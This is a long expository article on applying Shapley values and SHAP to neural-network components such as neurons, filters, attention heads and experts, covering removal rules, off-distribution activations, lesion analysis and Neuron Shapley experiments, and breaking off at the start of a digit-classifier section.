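# Shapley and SHAP scores for the internal components of neural networks: what they show and what they do not

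## Shapley values and SHAP for input features

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what players can gain by acting together. Since about 2010, machine-learning researchers have used it to explain the output of predictive models. The best-known family of methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treats the features of an input, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, as the players and splits one prediction among them. Other researchers apply the rule to parts inside a neural network to measure how much each part contributes to the network's output.

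### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function made up of many small arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers, which may represent the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), and returns numbers, such as a probability for each possible next token. The steps depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts these until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. After training, the weights are the same for every input, but each input produces its own intermediate results, called activations.

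Most networks arrange their steps in layers, each of which computes new activations from those of earlier layers. A neuron is a unit in a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. In image networks, a filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. Some networks also have parallel paths called branches, such as one for images and one for text, whose results merge later.

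Most language models use a design called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a full technical account of it. Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every token before it, then combines information from all of them in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block contains the neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Any of these parts, from a neuron to a whole layer, can be a component, which is a part that a researcher scores as one unit.

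In a transformer, heads and feed-forward blocks all add their results to one running sum, and the network computes its final scores from that sum. Ferrando and colleagues show that one can therefore write the score of a predicted token as a sum with one term per head and one per feed-forward block. But each term covers only the direct effect. A head in layer 3 also changes what the heads in layer 4 receive, and it may matter only through its effect on one of them. To assign credit to a component, it seems better to ask how much of the output would disappear without it, but the answer depends on which other components are still in place. The same difficulty arises with input features and with dividing credit among people, which is where Shapley's rule comes from.

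### A game with three players

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Suppose there are three. A coalition is any set of them, and the payoff function v gives the profit that each coalition earns:

- with nobody at work, v = 0
- alone, employee 1 earns 10, employee 2 earns 20 and employee 3 earns 0
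- employees 1 and 2 together earn 50, employees 1 and 3 earn 10, and employees 2 and 3 earn 20
- all three earn 50

If each employee takes what he or she would earn alone, only 30 of the 50 is paid out. If each takes what the company would lose without that person, the shares would be 30, 40 and 0, which add up to 70. Employees 1 and 2 earn more together than separately, and neither method determines how to divide the extra.

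Shapley's solution is to have the players arrive one at a time, in random order. Each receives his or her marginal contribution, the change in payoff on joining the coalition already there. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
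| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 30 | 0 |

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value in just this way, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. For a set N of n players, write π for an order of arrival and P for the set of players who come before player i in that order. Then

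$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right].$$

Many orders put the same people ahead of player i, so one can group them. A given coalition S comes just before i in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders: arrange the members of S, then place i, then arrange everyone else. That gives the second form, a weighted sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

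For player 1, the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody (adding 10), 1/6 for joining player 2 (adding 30), 1/6 for joining player 3 (adding 10) and 1/3 for joining both (adding 30). The weighted sum is again 20.

### The four properties

Shapley proved that this average is the only rule that satisfies four particular properties, two of which are visible in the example. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the payoff of the full group, here 20 + 30 + 0 = 50. This always holds because, in every order, the increases run from v of nobody up to v of everybody. The null player property means that a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing, as with player 3.

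Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. No two players here meet that condition, since player 1 earns 10 alone and player 2 earns 20, but symmetry can still be used together with the remaining property, additivity. Additivity requires that if a game is the sum of simpler games, a player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the simpler ones. The company's game is the sum of three. The first pays 10 whenever player 1 is present, the second pays 20 whenever player 2 is present, and the third pays 20 only when both are. Player 1 gets all 10 in the first game and player 2 gets all 20 in the second, because the other players in each are null players. In the third, players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them 10 each. The totals are 20 for player 1, 30 for player 2 and 0 for player 3.

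This calculation uses the idea behind the uniqueness proof rather than Shapley's formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarises the proof. Every payoff function that gives nothing to the empty coalition is a weighted sum of games that pay out only when every player in a particular set is present. The null player property, symmetry and efficiency fix the shares in each of these games, and additivity then fixes them for the original payoff function, so the four properties together determine the formula.

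They are still a substantive choice, as one of Shapley's own examples shows. Some players own a left glove and others a right glove. A pair is worth one dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right ones, the left glove's owner gets two thirds of the dollar and each right glove's owner gets one sixth. Yet either right glove is unnecessary while the other is there, and in a competitive market its price would be zero. Shapley's rule gives spare players some credit because they complete the pair in some orders of arrival.

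### From a prediction to a game

A predictive model does not come with a payoff function. It maps a complete input to an output, whereas a game assigns a number to every set of players, so someone has to construct the game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, did it as follows. Take a model f and one particular input x, for instance a loan applicant with an income, an age and a debt. The features are the players. The payoff of a coalition S is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in S:

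$$v(S)=E\left[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S\right].$$

The value of the full set of features is the actual prediction f(x), and the value of the empty set is the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. The Shapley values divide the difference between these two predictions among the features, so the base value plus all the Shapley values equals f(x).

SHAP uses an expectation because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. One older method trained a separate model for every subset of features. Ten features would require 1,024 models, most of which are not the model being explained. Lundberg and Lee keep the original model and fill in the missing features from background data, usually a sample of the training data. The payoff of age alone is the model's average output over many background rows, with the applicant's age substituted into each row.

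Under the formula above, the copied values should come from people of the applicant's age. There may be few matching rows, and there will be hardly any once several features are fixed, so Lundberg and Lee also allow a shortcut that treats the features as independent and copies from any row. SHAP's *API Reference*, the documentation for the software that grew out of the paper, lists a standard tool for tables that averages over a background dataset in this way. The choice of how to replace a missing feature's value is called the removal rule, and it is harder to make for components than for features.

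For a linear model, the shortcut makes a feature's share equal to its weight times its value minus the background average, with the subtraction done first. A SHAP value is always a comparison with some background. For example, if a model adds 2 points per year of age, a 50-year-old's SHAP value for age is +20 when the average age in the background is 40, and −20 when it is 60.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit the way Shapley values do. They described a sickness score that is 5 with either fever or cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked participants to assign credit when both symptoms were present. Shapley's rule gives each symptom 1, the average of the 5 points it adds when counted first and the 3 it subtracts when counted second. The most common human answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with the two rival methods tested. This is some evidence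 that people find Shapley's division natural, but it is no evidence about how SHAP fills in missing features, because participants knew the score for every combination of symptoms.

The remaining obstacle is cost, because each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three players need eight payoffs and twenty need more than a million, about the point at which Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible. Three methods are in wide use:

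- KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, with coefficients that estimate the Shapley values.
- TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), calculates the values exactly and quickly for models that consist of decision trees, by keeping track of what proportion of all coalitions ends up at each leaf.
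- DeepSHAP works out Shapley values for small pieces of a neural network and passes the credit back through them from the output to the input, which is fast but approximate.

KernelSHAP's estimates vary with which coalitions are sampled. DeepSHAP passes through the network's internal layers, but in its usual form it assigns the credit to the input features.

### What the properties leave open

Once the payoff function is fixed, only one rule satisfies all four properties, and it divides the payoff exactly. The properties place no condition on where that function came from. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing properties of the game with properties of the model. In one of their examples, a model predicts mortality from health data without using body mass index (BMI). Filling in missing features with values that fit the known ones gives BMI a large share, because it correlates with features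 the model does use, such as arm circumference and blood pressure. Filling them in from any row of the data, however, gives BMI nothing. The large share does not violate the null player property, because in that game learning someone's BMI changes the expected output. Both sets of scores satisfy all four properties. The choice between them depends on whether one wants to know which information goes along with the prediction or which inputs the model's formula uses.

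The choice of background, meaning the values that replace absent features, can change Shapley values even when the features are uncorrelated. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. If the background is 0 for both features, neither feature raises the output on its own, and each gets one half of the credit. If the background is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, replacing the first feature changes nothing, so the second gets all the credit. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each answer is correct for its own background.

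The choice of players is also open. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) deals with networks that accept a physical quantity, such as temperature along a rod, measured at any number of points. Each point is a player, so halving the distance between points divides the same kind of prediction among twice as many players.

Shapley cautioned in 1967 that a single number per coalition is not always an adequate description of a game. He set out conditions under which it is, including that the players can measure their gains on a common scale and transfer them freely. An economist can compare these conditions with the actual market. But when the game is a model's prediction, the analyst has made up the cases in which features are absent, and often no observation shows what the output "without blood pressure" should have been.

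## Turning network components into players

To score components, a researcher has to decide which parts of the network are players, what number to assign to each coalition, what replaces a missing part's output, and whether the remaining parts may adjust to its absence. Shapley's four properties hold whatever the researcher decides, but each decision can change the scores.

### Which parts are players

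Researchers have built such games at very different scales. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) treated each of the 17,216 filters in an image classifier as a player. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of 32 layers. Shapley's formula works with either choice of players, but splitting one player in two can change another player's score, even when that other player stays the same.

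Suppose components A and B can do the same job, and the network scores 1 if either is intact and 0 if both are missing. Whichever is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives A and B 1/2 each. Splitting B into two players changes A's score even though the network stays the same. If either half of B can do the job alone, the three players are interchangeable and get 1/3 each. If the job needs both halves, A contributes 1 unless both were added before it, which happens in a third of all orders, so A gets 2/3 and each half gets 1/6.

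The components that are not players also affect the scores, because they stay in place in every coalition and the Shapley values divide only what the players add to them. In the Mixtral game, every attention head keeps working throughout, so the experts' scores add up to the difference between the full model and a model with attention but no experts. Ghorbani and Zou similarly object to games whose only players are the neurons of one layer, because the scores leave out interactions with neurons in other layers.

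Whole layers can make a poor set of players. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, replacing any one layer's output with zeros makes the final output the same for every input. If the classes are equally common, accuracy then drops to chance. Whatever order the layers are added in, only the last one raises accuracy, so each of L layers gets exactly 1/L of the credit, whatever it computes. Transformers avoid this because each block adds to a running sum that continues without it.

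### Are neurons and heads the right units?

Engineers divide a network into neurons, heads and layers before training, and training does not necessarily put one function in each. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that two tasks relying on different features inside the same attention head will then appear to rely on the same component.

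Li and Subramani measured how much the choice of unit matters in five language models of up to about 4 billion parameters, on six tasks such as addition and science questions. For each input, they estimated how much each part affected the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its inputs. They set all the activations in a circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. When the parts were attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. A second method of estimating effects gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 for neurons.

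Neurons had a different weakness, in that few of those that mattered for one input belonged to the circuit for the whole task. The median share was 3.9%, against 88.6% for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani repeated the test in one model with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features, and got similar results. None of these scores are Shapley values, but Shapley values should have the same problems because the candidate players are the same. A high score for a feed-forward block may reflect work that every task needs, and a neuron's average score covers many inputs on which the neuron plays no part.

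### Parameter decomposition

One can also search for better units instead of choosing among existing ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does this for the weights of a small language model, rewriting each weight matrix as a sum of many simple matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the outgoing ones. Together with a small remainder, the subcomponents add up to the original weights, so the method does not replace the network with a model of another design.

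A separate network then predicts how important each subcomponent is for each token of every input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes as many of these values as possible towards 0, while requiring that the output not change much when the unimportant subcomponents are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and also runs an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination.

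The words "in any combination" rule out the common mistake of judging parts unimportant because removing them all at once leaves the output unchanged. Two parts can cancel each other, so that removing both has no effect on the output but removing only one ruins it. Testing them only together would wrongly pass both as unimportant.

Braun and colleagues show the difference on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six subcomponents switched on, the probability rises to 0.895, which makes it look as if those six explain the prediction. But when the adversary switched some of the others back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 subcomponents, and with those the lowest probability the adversary reached was 0.443.

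The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and on average 205 mattered at a given token. Most of those in the attention layers spread over several heads, which suggests that scoring heads separately can divide a single computation among several players. The decomposition is still far from meeting its own condition. Braun and colleagues measured the change in output by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 adversary steps and 40.2 after 320. They doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can also exploit random interference from parts that a given input does not use.

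Subcomponents could serve as players, but a subcomponent with an importance of 0 would not necessarily have a Shapley value of 0. The condition for an importance of 0 covers only coalitions that contain all the important subcomponents. An unimportant subcomponent may still contribute to a coalition that lacks one of them, and the Shapley value averages over those coalitions too.

### What a coalition earns

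The payoff can be any number computed from the altered network. For a language model, it is often the score or log-probability of one token. Ghorbani and Zou allow accuracy, loss or the gap in performance between demographic groups. Dixit and colleagues also use payoffs made up of many numbers. When the network generates faces, they treat each colour value of each pixel as a separate game, so each filter receives an image of scores. Text output must first be reduced to a number. For arithmetic answers, Dixit and colleagues counted the digits that would have to change to give the right result. Squared error would have penalized a wrong digit in the millions far more than one in the units.

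A local score concerns one input, and a global score concerns a dataset. When the payoff is an average over inputs, as accuracy is, additivity makes a component's global score the average of its local scores. This does not hold for a payoff such as accuracy on the worst-served group, which is not such an average. Averaging can also hide a component that matters. If a component adds 0.3 on half the inputs and subtracts 0.3 on the others, its global score is 0, the same as for a component that does nothing. In a classifier of handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues found neurons that helped with some digits and hurt with others.

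Accuracy has another drawback in games with many players, because it can't fall any further once the network gets every answer wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore selects heads by the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still change when accuracy is zero. In a Shapley calculation with accuracy as the payoff, a component's marginal contribution is 0 in every coalition too small to get any answer right, with or without that component. With log-probability as the payoff, these coalitions can contribute substantially to the scores.

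A component's score also depends on what the researcher compares the output with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure how far the altered model's predictions depart from the full model's, and mention the correct labels as the common alternative. A component that pushes the network towards a wrong answer gains credit under their measure but loses it under accuracy.

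### What replaces a removed component

As with input features, something has to stand in for what is missing. Li and Janson compare several removal rules that other researchers use and add one of their own, in which the replacement is a learned constant:

| Removal rule | What replaces the component's output | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero is a neutral value for later layers |
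| Mean | its average over a dataset | The average carries no information about the input |
| Resample | its output on another, randomly drawn input | Information about the wrong input does no special harm |
| Counterfactual | its output on a matched input in which the relevant detail differs | The two inputs differ only in that detail |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the lowest loss | The best constant comes closest to "no information" |

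Replacing a component's output with zero can give a different score from replacing it with its mean. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input. If later layers depend on that 5, replacing it with 0 may ruin the prediction, which gives the component a high score. Replacing it with its mean, which is also 5, changes nothing, so the component is a null player. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) more generally describes a head's output as an average plus a variation that depends on the input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the variation.

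Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement inserts other information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any training example. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) gives an example of spoofing in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The model ranks "Yahoo" first when asked who owns Yahoo! Tech. When Guo, Du and Chen replaced the output of the first feed-forward block with its output on a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival, "Yahoo" fell to 95th place because the replacement supplied the wrong content.

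To measure only the effect of deletion, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Drawing the replacement at random, independently of the input, cannot do better, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants. In their test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero and 33% as much as the mean. They attribute the extra damage under zero and the mean entirely to spoofing.

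The best constant has to be found by training. For each component, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network behind a behaviour, starts from the mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps. In a Shapley game, a constant fitted while every other component is intact may not be the best one when half of them are missing, but fitting new constants for every coalition would multiply the computation.

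### Activations that training never produced

Removing many parts at once makes the problem worse. Later layers learned their weights with all the earlier parts working, so they may respond unpredictably to combinations of activations that never arose during training.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that, under quite general conditions, enough swaps of neuron values between inputs will push the activations outside their natural region. Suppose the joint activations of two neurons always lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and one input produces the point (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The exception is a region shaped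 like a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the other.

Grant and colleagues then examined three common methods of altering activations. In each, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This can be harmless, since nothing downstream changes if the next layer does not respond to the direction in which an activation has moved. It is harmful when the altered activation opens a pathway that ordinary inputs do not use, because the network may then produce the expected answer by an unusual route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) mentions related work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who found that activation patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and the substituted activation.

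Shapley values depend heavily on how the network performs with many components missing. In a random order of arrival, a player is equally likely to come at any position, so about half of its marginal contributions come from networks in which at least half of the players are missing. Ghorbani and Zou observe that a network with very few filters left performs at or close to zero. To save time, they set the marginal contributions of the remaining filters to 0 once the network's performance falls below a chosen threshold.

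### Conditional and interventional removal

Users of SHAP have argued over a similar problem with the two ways of filling in missing input features. The conditional version uses values that fit the known ones, while the interventional version uses values from any row, which may give the model combinations that never occur. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, objected that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model does not use, as happened with body mass index in the mortality example of Chen and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is correct, not just a shortcut. In their view, the question is how the output changes when someone sets the model's inputs, and correlations between features in the outside world are irrelevant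 to that.

For components, the strictly conditional option hardly exists. It would mean drawing a missing head's output from runs in which the intact parts had the same activations as they have now. But the activations that enter a layer determine what it computes. If everything that feeds a head in layer 4 is intact, the head's actual output is the only one possible, so "removing" the head changes nothing. Li and Janson identify these deterministic relations as a challenge specific to internal components. Component games are therefore interventional, which produces unnatural activations.

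Some rules take replacement activations from inputs similar to the original. The counterfactual rule uses an input that shares most of its words with the original. Guo and colleagues pick each replacement from the ten inputs that most resemble the original in how confidently the model answers and how much each layer contributes to the answer. These replacements stay closer to natural activations, but they may also carry information about the original input, which would leave the component only partly removed.

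### How much the removal rule changes the results

The choice of replacement rule has a large measured effect on results for single components. In Li and Janson's test, the ranking under the counterfactual rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking under the zero rule, 0.83 with the mean and 0.91 with the best constant, where 1 means the same order. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether removing one head at a time could identify GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing one head at a time scored 0.60 with zero, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean. The paper's proposed method, which removes heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all the rules tested.

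Guo and colleagues report an even sharper change. On factual questions, GPT-2 small's first feed-forward block ranked 9th of 24 groups of components by zero removal and 1st by their score, which swaps in activations from another input. The removal rule may not explain the whole change in rank, because their score also squares each change in the output, and in one of their checks the block came first under zero and mean removal too.

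The exact point at which a component is changed can affect the scores more than one would expect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compares two pieces of code that remove the same heads from the same model on the same inputs, but at different points in the attention block. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.11, and they shared none of their top five heads. One version was faulty, but it came from existing code and was not written to fail.

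When researchers remove whole sets of components, the replacement rules tend to agree better. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with the mean in place of zero, and the accuracy losses under the two rules correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons. But *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that the agreement depends on how much of the network remains. In a 12-layer model, replacing the components that seemed to carry a prediction changed it in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases, respectively.

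Oskin explains why zero looks so much better in the second test. Most of what the components write at a given position pushes away from the predicted token. Setting the rest to zero removes this opposition, so the token's score can end up higher than in the intact model. A Shapley average includes coalitions of every size between Oskin's two tests, so its sensitivity to the removal rule probably lies between theirs as well. However, these experiments measured single removals and fixed sets of components, not Shapley values.

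### Weights that stay frozen

In nearly all of these games, the weights stay fixed when a component is removed. Ghorbani and Zou avoid retraining because even a brief run for each coalition would take too much computation. Retraining would also produce a different network from the one being explained, which is why Lundberg and Lee keep the original model when features are missing.

A payoff computed with frozen weights measures how well the trained network does without certain components. A network trained without them from the start might have learned the task just as well, so a high score is not evidence that the architecture needs the component. If someone shrinks a network and then continues training it, the scores will probably overstate how much performance is lost, since the remaining components can learn the missing function.

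A component that is present in a coalition keeps its weights, but its output can change. If a head in layer 2 is missing, a head in layer 5 receives different inputs and computes something else, even though it counts as present. Input features behave differently, since an applicant's age stays 50 whichever other features the analyst removes. When a component joins a coalition, its marginal contribution therefore includes the effects of every change it causes in the later components already there, so its score includes work that those components do in response to its output.

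## Scoring components by removing combinations of them

The most direct way to estimate component scores follows the definition of the Shapley value. A researcher removes all the components one at a time in a random order, records how much the payoff changes at each step, repeats this with many other orders and averages the changes for each component.

### One ordering at a time

Take a network with three components, A, B and C, and let the payoff be its accuracy. The intact network answers 90% of the test questions correctly, and with all three components removed it answers 10% correctly. The procedure is:

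1. Draw a random order, for instance B, C, A.
2. Remove B and measure accuracy again. If it falls from 90% to 70%, B's marginal contribution is 20 points.
3. Remove C as well, while B is still missing. If accuracy stays at 70%, C's contribution is 0.
4. Remove A. Accuracy falls from 70% to 10%, so A's contribution is 60 points.
5. Restore everything, draw another order and repeat. A component's score is the average of its contributions.

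Suppose the second order is A, B, C, and accuracy falls to 40%, then to 10%, and then stays there. A gets 50 points, B 30 and C 0, so the averages over the two orders are 55, 25 and 0. They add up to 80, the gap between the intact network and the empty one. The drops in every order add up to this gap, so sampled scores satisfy efficiency exactly, even when each score is still far from its true value.

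Removing components one at a time from the full network is equivalent to adding them to an empty one in the reverse order, so the result is the same average over the orders in which components are added. The method also uses evaluations efficiently. The payoff measured after removing one component is the starting point for measuring the next, so each new evaluation yields one marginal contribution.

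With n components and m orderings, the procedure needs at most n × m evaluations after the first, or 256,000 for 256 components and 1,000 orderings. The actual number is slightly lower because every ordering ends with the same empty network and a researcher can reuse the stored payoff of any coalition that comes up twice. An exact calculation would need 2²⁵⁶ evaluations, a 78-digit number, while removing each component once from the intact network needs only 256. Each evaluation runs the altered network on a whole set of test inputs. The sampling error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of orderings, so halving it takes four times as many orderings.

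### From brain lesions to networks

Neuroscientists worked on this problem before machine-learning researchers did. A classical way to find out what a part of the brain does is to study what an animal or a patient can no longer do when that part is damaged. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that damaging one part at a time is inadequate even for simple neuronal systems. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which computes Shapley values from experiments that disable several parts at once. They tried it on a model of the neurons that control swimming in the lamprey, and on data from experiments that temporarily disabled parts of cats' brains by cooling.

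An artificial network makes a better test, because a researcher can remove and restore any part and look inside. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen both its connections and their weights. The network received 12 numbers summarising two frames of the game and chose one of six actions. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player. Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced every unit and cut every connection, first one at a time and then in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orderings.

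Removing one component at a time gave puzzling results. Silencing either of two input units did serious damage, while silencing unit 0 changed little. But cutting the loop from unit 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though silencing unit 0 also disables that loop, along with the unit's ten other connections.

With combined removals, unit 0 ranked first among the units and its loop first among the connections. The connection from input unit −4 to unit 0 had a large negative score, although cutting it alone had made almost no difference. Fakhar and Hilgetag examined the units' activity to find out why. Unit 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, unit 0 becomes overactive and the player mostly does nothing, which ruins its game score. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes the excitation,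 and performance recovers. Neuroscientists have seen such recoveries after a second lesion in cats and human patients, and call them paradoxical lesion effects.

This account explains the scores of the two connections better than the score of unit 0. The loop is useful because it restrains unit 0, so it isn't needed when unit 0 is silenced. Since silencing unit 0 in the intact network barely reduced performance, it must rank first because of coalitions in which other units are missing too. The single removals are a better guide to which units the working network needs.

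Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between the units' activities. These changes agreed with the losses from single removals but not with the Shapley values. They warn that this agreement can create false confidence because both measures come from the same single removals. They are also cautious about their own method. They used the Shapley values to decide where to look, and worked out the mechanism by studying the activity of four units and the connections between them.

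### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou extended the method to networks of a practical size in 2020. A plain calculation over 1,000 orderings of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, would take more than 17 million evaluations. They replaced each removed filter's output with its average over a set of validation images, and used two shortcuts to make the calculation feasible.

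The first is early truncation, which counts the remaining contributions in an ordering as zero once accuracy falls below a floor. Inception-v3's accuracy collapsed after about 10% of its filters were removed at random, so truncation avoids roughly nine tenths of the computation. With accuracy as the payoff, almost all of the credit therefore depends on how the network behaves with fewer than a tenth of its filters missing.

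The second shortcut treats the sampling as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm must divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown value. For each filter, the algorithm keeps a running average and a range that probably contains the true score. To find the top 100 filters, it stops sampling a filter once the filter's whole range lies above or below the 100th-largest estimate, and continues sampling those near the boundary. In a smaller network, SqueezeNet, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. The method needs fewer samples because the user wants only the list of top filters, so rough scores are enough for the rest.

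The calculation for Inception-v3 used 3,000 orderings and took 21 hours on 100 machines. Most orderings ended after fewer than 1,500 removals, which would make about 4.5 million evaluations, but Ghorbani and Zou report 45 million. Each evaluation used a random batch of 128 images.

On images that had not been used to compute the scores, removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, but this is a weak baseline, because 20 filters are about 0.1% of the total and the network tolerates far larger random removals. Neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, is a stronger baseline. Reducing accuracy to the level of guessing took 30 filters when they were ranked by Shapley value and about twice as many when they were ranked by conductance.

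The payoff can also be the fraction of images of a single class, such as zebras, that the network recognises. Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then ranked the rest by their value for the class. For four classes, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. Recognition fell more than when filters were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, by the size of their weights or by the size of their responses.

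Two other experiments used the scores to repair a network without retraining it:

- **Unequal accuracy.** A SqueezeNet trained to classify faces by gender was right for only 54.7% of black women in a test set with equal numbers from four groups. Ghorbani and Zou took accuracy on half of this set as the payoff and removed the filters with the most negative scores. On the other half, accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and the average over all groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original dataset fell only a little.
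- **Adversarial attacks.** An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. Here the payoff was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attacker's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while normal accuracy fell from 74% to 67%.

Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters the second repair removed can design a new attack on the altered network. Attacks designed on other networks, without access to this one, succeeded 37% less often on average.

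The two repairs use opposite ends of the ranking. Making accuracy more equal requires finding the filters with the most negative scores, so a list of the most important filters doesn't help. In the adversarial experiment, the payoff rises with the attacker's success, so the repair removes the filters with the highest scores, and a correct list of the top filters is enough.

### Scores for each part of the output

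Ghorbani and Zou reduced the network's behaviour to one number per coalition. Dixit and colleagues published a general software package for MSA that also accepts outputs with many numbers. It computes the difference between the outputs before and after a removal element by element, so a component's score, which they call a Shapley mode, has the same shape as the output. This requires no extra network evaluations, because a single run yields every element of the output. They tested the package on three kinds of network.

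#### Handwritten digits

The first networks classified handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons. Dixit and colleagues trained them without regularization and with two common forms of it, L1 and L2, which penalize large weights. They ran ten trials of each setting and calculated a score for each neuron on each of the ten digits, setting removed neurons to zero.

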